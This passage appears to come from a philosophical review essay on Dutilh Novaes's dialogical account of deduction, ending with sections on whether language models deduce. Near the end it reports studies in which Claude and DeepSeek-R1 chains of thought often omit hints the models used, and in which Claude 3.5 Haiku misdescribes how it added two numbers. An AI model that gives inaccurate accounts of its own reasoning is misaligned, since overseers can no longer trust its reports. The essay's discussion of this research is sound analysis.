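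Dutilh Novaes leaves the norms for finding counterexamples to model theory. This gives the Skeptic a standard, but model theory already defines validity, so the game relies on that definition instead of explaining validity. French's formal version has a similar limit. He defines the players' moves directly from the rules of a proof system, then shows that the Prover has a winning strategy exactly when those rules yield a proof. The result is useful, but it cannot show that the rules are the right ones, because the game already assumes them.

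None of this refutes a theory about a practice, but it does mean that the Prover–Skeptic game cannot be the source of all human ability to infer. People could have made sound inferences long before debate gave them an explicit standard for judging them, just as children speak grammatically before they can state any rules of grammar.

### Why the Prover cannot lose

Mendonça reads the book as holding that an argument is valid because no Skeptic can defeat it, rather than the other way round. On this reading, necessity consists in the Prover's having a strategy that no opponent can beat. Yet Peregrin quotes the first chapter as conceding that "we may never come to a fully convincing account of the necessity involved".

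The two reports are compatible if the unbeatable strategy describes what people came to demand of arguments, and the concession leaves open why some arguments meet that demand. No Skeptic will ever find two even numbers with an odd sum, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for all whole numbers a and b. This equation would hold even if the Athenians had never debated.

Mendonça also takes the book to show that necessity is a contingent feature of logical consequence, since early Indian and Chinese thinkers did not require it of a good inference. But although a community can choose whether to require necessity, it can't choose which arguments have it. In *Resenha do livro "The Dialogical Roots of Deduction", da Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, a review in Portuguese, da Conceição Silva and Silva go further, writing that, on the dialogical view, logic is not tied to a realm of Platonic forms. History alone cannot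 establish this, because a Platonist, who thinks that mathematical truths hold independently of people, could accept that the Greeks learned to care about proof by arguing with one another.

The book therefore explains why people wanted arguments that never fail, but it has no settled explanation of why some arguments never fail. According to Stovall, its concluding chapter also leaves open whether deduction is justified.

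### What a deduction is good for

Mendonça's own objection is about the usefulness of deduction. Hintikka gave the name *scandal of deduction* to the old puzzle of how anyone can learn from a proof if a valid conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Dutilh Novaes accepts that a valid argument yields no new information about its subject matter, and she thinks less demanding methods, such as reasoning about probabilities, serve us better for most purposes. She looks for the point of deduction in social life instead. As Mendonça recounts, she conjectures that argument began as a middle course between fighting and fleeing, a "symbolic fight" that let people deal with a disagreement and stay on good terms.

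Mendonça replies that someone who discovers that an argument is valid does learn something, namely how certain sentences are related. When mathematicians showed that the abc conjecture implies the Fermat–Catalan conjecture, a claim about sums of powers of whole numbers, they learned that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. People need this kind of information to keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to.

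Mendonça is right, and Dutilh Novaes can accept his correction with little change to her account. The correction also improves her answer to the "Dawkins question" of why anyone would play a logical game, because it gives the Skeptic something to gain from a successful proof. One could go further than Mendonça does. The boy in the *Meno* presumably thought he had learned something about squares, and it would be strange to say he had learned only about sentences.

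### Different replies, different logics

French uses the game to defend logical pluralism, whose supporters have to explain how several logics can all be correct accounts of validity. French starts from the idea that a Prover should explain why a conclusion follows, and that a good explanation depends on the audience's interests. Different audiences may therefore hold the Prover to different standards.

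His main example is *contraction*, a rule that lets the Prover use a granted premise as often as needed. Suppose the Skeptic grants two things:

p

if p, then (if p then q)

The Prover wants to reach q. Using p once gives "if p then q", and using p again gives q. The argument is valid with contraction, but without it the first step uses up the only p, and the Skeptic would have to grant p twice.

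Some mathematicians have cared about this restriction, though it can seem artificial. In 1905 Gerhard Hessenberg proved the Desargues axiom of plane geometry from some standard axioms and three uses of another, the Pappus axiom, and geometers took an interest in the number of uses. French suggests that they were following a stricter norm, which requires a Prover to show both that the conclusion follows and how often each assumption is needed.

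To model a stricter Skeptic in such a game, French deliberately changes only the replies that the Prover may give. The Skeptic's challenges remain mechanical, so a solitary Prover can still simulate them whichever logic is in force. French treats a second rule, *weakening*, in the same way. This rule allows premises that play no part in reaching the conclusion, and an audience that wants only relevant evidence might forbid it. Keeping or dropping each rule gives four versions of the game, and in each the Prover has a winning strategy exactly when the conclusion is provable with the permitted rules.

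A *monist*, who thinks that only one logic is correct, can easily reply that the Desargues axiom follows from the others without qualification, and that the number of times a proof uses Pappus is an interesting further fact about the proof. French admits that his reading of the case is not the only one. He also differs from JC Beall and Restall, the best-known defenders of logical pluralism, who do not make logic relative to communities of inquiry.

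Dutilh Novaes is a pluralist too. In passages that Brandom quotes, she says that different logical systems correspond to different kinds of dialogue. A legitimate system, she says, must correspond to a dialogue that people "may actually feel compelled to engage in". This rules out systems that nobody would have a reason to use, though she grants that the criteria still need much work.

Brandom takes the game outside deduction. Everyday reasons are usually *defeasible*, meaning that further information can overturn them. A dry match will light if someone strikes it, but not in a room without air. Brandom's student Yao Fan wrote a program in which a Claimant and a Critic argue using reasons of this kind, in an artificial language of seven sentences. In one set-up, sentences 1 and 3 each support sentence 2, but together they do not. In one sample dialogue of 45 moves, the Claimant failed to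 defend the original proposal, but the players ended up agreeing on four other sentences that both were entitled to assert.

Brandom regards this as a sign of how widely the idea of dialogical roots can apply. It also shows that defending and challenging claims is not enough to produce deduction, since people can do both with reasons that sometimes fail. Deduction must also depend on the Skeptic being free to cite any situation that fits the premises, however far-fetched.

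### The adversary method

Feminist philosophers have questioned whether opposition is a good model for reasoning. Janice Moulton, in *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983), criticised what she called the adversary method, the assumption that philosophers should test a claim against the strongest possible opposition. She argued that people confuse aggression with competence, which puts women at a disadvantage because others are quicker to disapprove of aggression in them. She also thought the method made for worse philosophy, because counterexamples can refute an isolated claim but do little to help anyone build a better one.

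Trudy Govier defended a limited form of opposition, the minimal conflict involved in thinking that someone who denies one's view is mistaken. She distinguished this from hostility and rudeness, which arguers can do without. Phyllis Rooney objected that even this is misleading, because disagreeing with a claim does not make the person who holds it an opponent. For example, a passenger loses nothing when a friend tells her that the train leaves at six, not seven.

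In the book, Dutilh Novaes discusses the feminist criticism, and her model answers much of it. The Prover and Skeptic have opposed tasks but share the aim of finding out what follows, and none of the Skeptic's moves requires hostility. In *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2021), she rejects both the view that argument should never be adversarial and the view that it always is. How adversarial an argument should be depends on its circumstances, especially how far the parties' interests already conflict.

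Her narrow view of where deduction occurs also helps. Mendonça points out that a Skeptic has to suspend the usual charitable assumption that others are mostly right, and look for errors instead. This would be tiresome in everyday conversation, but Dutilh Novaes finds deduction mainly in mathematics and a few other regulated settings, such as philosophy. Her account only partly answers Moulton's point about counterexamples. Lakatos's pupils did reach a better theorem through their objections, but someone still had to construct it, and in the Prover–Skeptic game the Prover has to do that.

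### Trust and power

Dutilh Novaes has since turned from deduction to argument in general, where people often lack a common goal. In *The Role of Trust in Argumentation* (2020), she argues that trust matters a great deal in argument, even though listeners can judge the reasons for themselves instead of taking the speaker's word. Her example is vaccine hesitancy, where people who distrust health authorities may never seriously consider the authorities' arguments. In *Can Arguments Change Minds?* (2023), she adds that people must first choose whom to listen to, so the source of an argument may affect its success more than its content does.

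In *Reason and Power in Argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes (2026) extends this work to differences in power and conflicts of interest. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln (2026) lists the book's publication date as 30 November 2026. In its description of the book, the publisher criticises accounts of argument that assume unlimited cognitive abilities, equal social standing and shared goals.

The Prover–Skeptic model makes assumptions of this sort. The Prover has to satisfy even a Skeptic who knows far more than any real person, and the two players want to learn the same thing. These assumptions are reasonable in an account of what makes a proof good, and Dutilh Novaes's later work gives no reason to think that a valid step becomes invalid when a powerful person takes it. But they matter when the model is used to describe real mathematicians. When Edward Nelson, a Princeton professor, announced a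 proof that arithmetic was inconsistent, Terence Tao examined it within days. An unknown amateur who made the same claim might not have found anyone to check the proof.

Power also affects what a Skeptic's silence means. In the game, the Prover succeeds when the Skeptic has no reasonable questions left. A student who stops asking a famous professor "why does that follow?" may have understood the proof or may have decided it would be unwise to keep asking.

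## Do the outputs of language models count as deduction on this model?

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system that learns to continue text from a huge body of examples, usually with further training in answering questions and solving problems. Dutilh Novaes does not appear to have published a view on whether LLMs deduce, so others have to work out what her model implies about them. *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes her account of proof as "primarily about human agents and their interactions". Her book leaves some room for other agents. She writes there that an account of logic must rest on practices that the agents concerned would have good reason to engage in, and that these agents are "most plausibly, but not necessarily, human agents".

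Whether a text is a deduction is a separate question from whether its producer deduced anything. A student who copies a proof from a textbook hands in a deduction without having done the reasoning. Similarly, an LLM's output could meet every requirement of the Prover–Skeptic game, and it would still be an open question whether the LLM had played either part.

### Probabilistic and computer proofs

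Dutilh Novaes briefly discusses computational and probabilistic proofs together in her chapter on mathematical practice. She had earlier explained her view of probabilistic proofs in *Deductive proofs* (2012), a blog post about the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers.

If 91 were prime, raising any whole number from 1 to 90 to the 45th power and dividing by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90. The number 2 leaves 57, so 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). But 10 leaves 90, and 18 of the 90 possible choices leave 1 or 90 and so don't show that 91 is not prime. In the full version of the test, at most a quarter of the choices fail in this way for any odd number that is not prime. The chance that such a number passes the test on 20 random picks is therefore below one in a trillion.

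Mathematicians still don't accept a run of successful picks as a proof, although a very long conventional proof may be more likely to contain a mistake. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) attributes this to the fact that such proofs are not transferable, since the reader has to know that the picks were random. Someone who wanted to pass 91 off as prime could report only successful picks, such as 10. Dutilh Novaes traces the refusal to trust the author back to debate, where an opponent is by definition untrustworthy.

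Easwaran replied under her post that mathematicians do learn many results on other people's word, and that transferability only ensures that no accepted result has to depend on someone's word. Another reader pointed out that someone who uses the classification of finite simple groups without checking its enormous proof can write "if the classification holds, then my result holds". In the Prover–Skeptic game, the Prover would then be asking the Skeptic to grant one more premise.

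Mathematicians accept some proofs that computers partly carry out, and Easwaran counts these as transferable, presumably because any expert can rerun the program. Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* contrasts William McCune's half-page computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra with a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples by Marijn Heule and collaborators. Though short, McCune's proof contains substitutions so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. A reader can check every line of such a proof and still not see why anyone would have thought of it.

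Dutilh Novaes's book also mentions the Kepler conjecture, according to which no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. The referees, acting as human Skeptics, worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain of the proof, but they ran out of stamina before they could check everything. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

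### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's LLM, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reports that further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version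 posted on November 25.

Dutilh Novaes has not applied her three features of deduction to this proof, but they apply readily. Lean's checks ensure necessary truth-preservation, since the program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes only the usual axioms. The first check concerns what the Prover claims and the second what the Skeptic has granted, and both take far less work than checking the steps.

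Lean does only part of the Skeptic's job. Like the Skeptic in French's formal game, it mechanically requires grounds for each claim and never offers a counterexample. If someone tries to prove that a product is even only if both factors are even, Lean will reject every attempt, but the rejection will not include a counterexample such as 2 × 3 or show whether the claim is false or the proof is merely incomplete.

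Belief-bracketing raises no difficulty, because Lean's verdict does not depend on what anyone believes. Mathematicians had in any case been granting the Riemann hypothesis and its relatives for the sake of argument for decades. Gary Miller's original primality test of 1976 involved no random picks. It tried every candidate up to a certain bound, and the bound was sufficient only if a generalized form of the hypothesis was true. Michael Rabin later removed that assumption by choosing candidates at random. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed that Alpöge's proof covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is the form that Miller's method needs. A successful run of Miller's test is therefore now a proof that a number is prime. (Mathematicians already had other tests that needed neither luck nor an unproved hypothesis.)

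Perspicuity is harder to assess. At one line a minute, reading 17 million lines would take about 140 working years, and reading 76,000 would take about eight months. The one-line "proof" of Fermat's last theorem leaves out everything the reader needs. The longer version has the opposite fault, with so much detail that the reader can't easily find what matters. Dutilh Novaes observes in the book that too much detail makes a proof tedious and therefore worse at communicating.

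The shorter version is a large improvement, though McCune's half page shows that a short proof can still be hard to follow. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. Dutilh Novaes's requirement of perspicuity fits the claim that correctness is not sufficient. If the proof were correct but number theorists could not yet follow it, it would be a defective deduction on her usage, but they could repair it by writing a new exposition without changing the theorem.

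### Dialogue in chains of thought

Lean checks finished proofs, which contain only the Prover's side. The working that precedes a proof is a better place to look for an internalized Skeptic. Many LLMs write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before their final answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that successful chains of thought work like a conversation between people with different views.

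They collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems, including some in logic, mathematics and science. Two of the LLMs, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had learned to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, in which correct answers are rewarded. The others, including the closely related DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, had not. They used another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to record whether each chain contained questions and answers, shifts in perspective, conflicts between perspectives or attempts to reconcile them. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's (average correlation 0.76).

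After adjusting for the problem and the length of the chain, Kim and colleagues found questions and answers 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's chains than in DeepSeek-V3's, and 46 points more often in QwQ-32B's than in its relative's. Conflict between perspectives, the behaviour closest to the Skeptic's, was 29 points more common in QwQ-32B's chains. For DeepSeek-R1, they list increases only in the other three behaviours, although its chains also expressed disagreement, antagonism or tension 16 points more often. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected an assumption by writing "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without correcting itself.

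Kim and colleagues also tested whether the dialogue caused the better answers, since these comparisons do not show that it did. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and accuracy improved. They also trained two small models on tasks that included Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They rewarded only correct answers and formatting, yet self-questioning and shifts of perspective became more frequent. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster under these rewards than models first trained on monologues, particularly early on.

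The interventions are stronger evidence than the counts, but their results have more than one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues report that the surprise feature helped partly by encouraging strategies such as checking earlier steps. Perhaps checking accounts for the whole improvement, and the conversational tone only accompanies it. This would matter little to the Prover–Skeptic model, since the Skeptic's job is to check, whatever the tone.

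A more serious limitation is that Countdown rewards search. A player can try combinations at random and easily verify that 7 × 4 + 2 works. Dialogue that helps a model explore possibilities may not help it build an argument in which every step is guaranteed. Kim and colleagues found minimal dialogue on basic logical deduction and much more on graduate-level science. This could be because the Skeptic is silent on easy deductions, as in a textbook proof, but the chains are a weak test of internalization if both the Skeptic's objections and its silence count as signs of it.

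### A language model as Skeptic

Allen's (2026) *Elenchus* system, named after Socratic refutation, applies Dutilh Novaes's model directly by giving the Skeptic's part to an LLM. A human expert states which claims about a topic they accept and which they deny, and the LLM looks for *tensions*, meaning combinations that nobody could coherently maintain. If the expert accepts "it is raining" but denies "the streets are wet", the LLM might propose that these positions are in tension. The expert can then withdraw a claim, refine it or contest the tension. The final record includes only the tensions that the expert accepts, written as implications such as "if it is raining, the streets are wet".

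The expert thus makes the final decision, so a spurious tension takes up one of the expert's turns but does not enter the record. A tension that the LLM misses is worse, because it goes unnoticed. Allen acknowledges this problem and leaves it for future work.

Allen tried the system on PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with a co-editor of the PROV specifications as the human respondent. The LLM extracted ten initial claims from a 350-word section of the standard and then generated seven challenges. The standard describes an entity as a thing with fixed aspects, and one challenge was about what happens when an entity changes. The respondent answered that what counts as the same entity depends on the context. The dialogue ended with 19 claims and nine implications, and the respondent had withdrawn one claim after remembering that another document extended it.

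Six of the seven challenges matched issues that the standard's designers had faced, which an earlier history of the project had reconstructed from 8,820 emails, 666 issue reports and 152 teleconferences. The match is impressive for one session, but Allen says it is no evidence of discovery, since the respondent already knew the standard thoroughly. There was also no comparison with another method or expert. The history had been in print since 2015, so the LLM may have learned about some of the issues during training.

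Allen puts more weight on the logical structure of the result. In the record, one claim about entities implies a second, but not when a third claim is added as a premise. Allen links such patterns to decisions by PROV-O's designers. But the record contains only the exact implications that the respondent accepted, plus trivial ones in which a claim implies itself. Any implication with an extra premise is therefore missing unless someone proposed it separately. The respondent never judged that the extra premise defeated the inference, so the pattern comes from how Allen built the record and is weak evidence about PROV-O's design.

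This structure also means that Elenchus does not produce deductions in Dutilh Novaes's sense, because adding a premise can never defeat a valid deduction. The case does show that an LLM can raise questions that an expert takes seriously, but it did not test whether an LLM can find a counterexample to a mathematical step, which is a different skill.

### Can a language model deduce?

On the Prover–Skeptic model, it is fairly easy to count an LLM's text as deduction, although Dutilh Novaes has not drawn this inference. The players judge moves in public. If an LLM writes that m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), the line is no less valid because an LLM wrote it, and a Skeptic can look for counterexamples and ask for reasons exactly as if a student had written it.

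Dutilh Novaes's model also weakens the objection that LLMs cannot deduce because they have no beliefs, since a deducer is supposed to set beliefs aside, or "bracket" them, anyway. Even if bracketing requires having beliefs, LLMs have something that can interfere with deduction as beliefs do. In experiments that Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues first reported in 2022, LLMs judged arguments partly by whether the conclusions were believable, much like the students whom Evans, Barston and Pollard tested. Those LLMs are now old, so the result is little evidence of how well current ones bracket, but it suggests that an LLM can be better or worse at bracketing.

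The "Dawkins question" of why anyone would play is harder to answer for an LLM, which may have no stake in whether a conclusion follows. Training rewards correct answers, but a reward that shapes an LLM's behaviour is not obviously a reason the LLM has. The people who use an LLM, however, often have good reasons. Number theorists wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, which explains why they would set up the exchange and check the result. Their reasons make the LLM a contributor to a deductive practice, but do not settle whether it participates as a mathematician does.

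Research on open-ended debate gives some reason for caution. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that LLMs could keep up a convincing debate but could not demonstrate an understanding of its deeper structure when questioned. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) reports that building argumentation frameworks into prompts seems to improve LLMs' performance without bringing them close to human discussants. However, convincing an audience is only part of the Prover's task, and a Skeptic should stop a persuasive Prover who skips steps. Debate is also much less structured than proof, so an LLM that is a poor partner in an argument about abortion may still produce proof steps that Lean accepts.

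It is less clear whether an LLM can act as its own Skeptic. When one LLM writes both the proposal and the objection, the same gap in its training can cause errors in both. People face this problem too, which is why mathematicians send their proofs to referees. A second copy of the LLM may not be much more independent, since it has the same gaps. Lean is far more independent, because it checks each step regardless of how plausible the step looks. So the best current arrangement for mathematics resembles the older one between people, with the LLM as a Prover that is free to guess and Lean as the Skeptic.

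Luciano Floridi and colleagues raised a broader doubt in December 2025, arguing that LLMs only appear to perform abduction. On their view, an LLM's text has the right form because the LLM has learned from people who reasoned that way, but the LLM does not itself look for explanations and test them. Extending this argument to deduction would take a further step. Even then, it would count against the claim that the LLM deduces, but would not affect whether its text counts as a deduction. Learning from other people's reasoning does not disqualify the LLM either, since Dutilh Novaes thinks humans learn deduction the same way, so the difference must lie in what the learner can do afterwards.

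Chains of thought alone cannot settle this question, because they may misrepresent how an LLM reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the LLM described adding the units and carrying the one.

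That explanation is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95. Published proofs don't record their authors' thoughts either, and mathematicians routinely leave out false starts. But internalization is a claim about what happens in the reasoner, so the words "wait, is that step valid?" in a chain of thought are poor evidence for it unless the question affects the reasoning that follows. Researchers could test this by deleting the question, or replacing it with a bad objection, and checking whether the LLM still corrects the faulty step.
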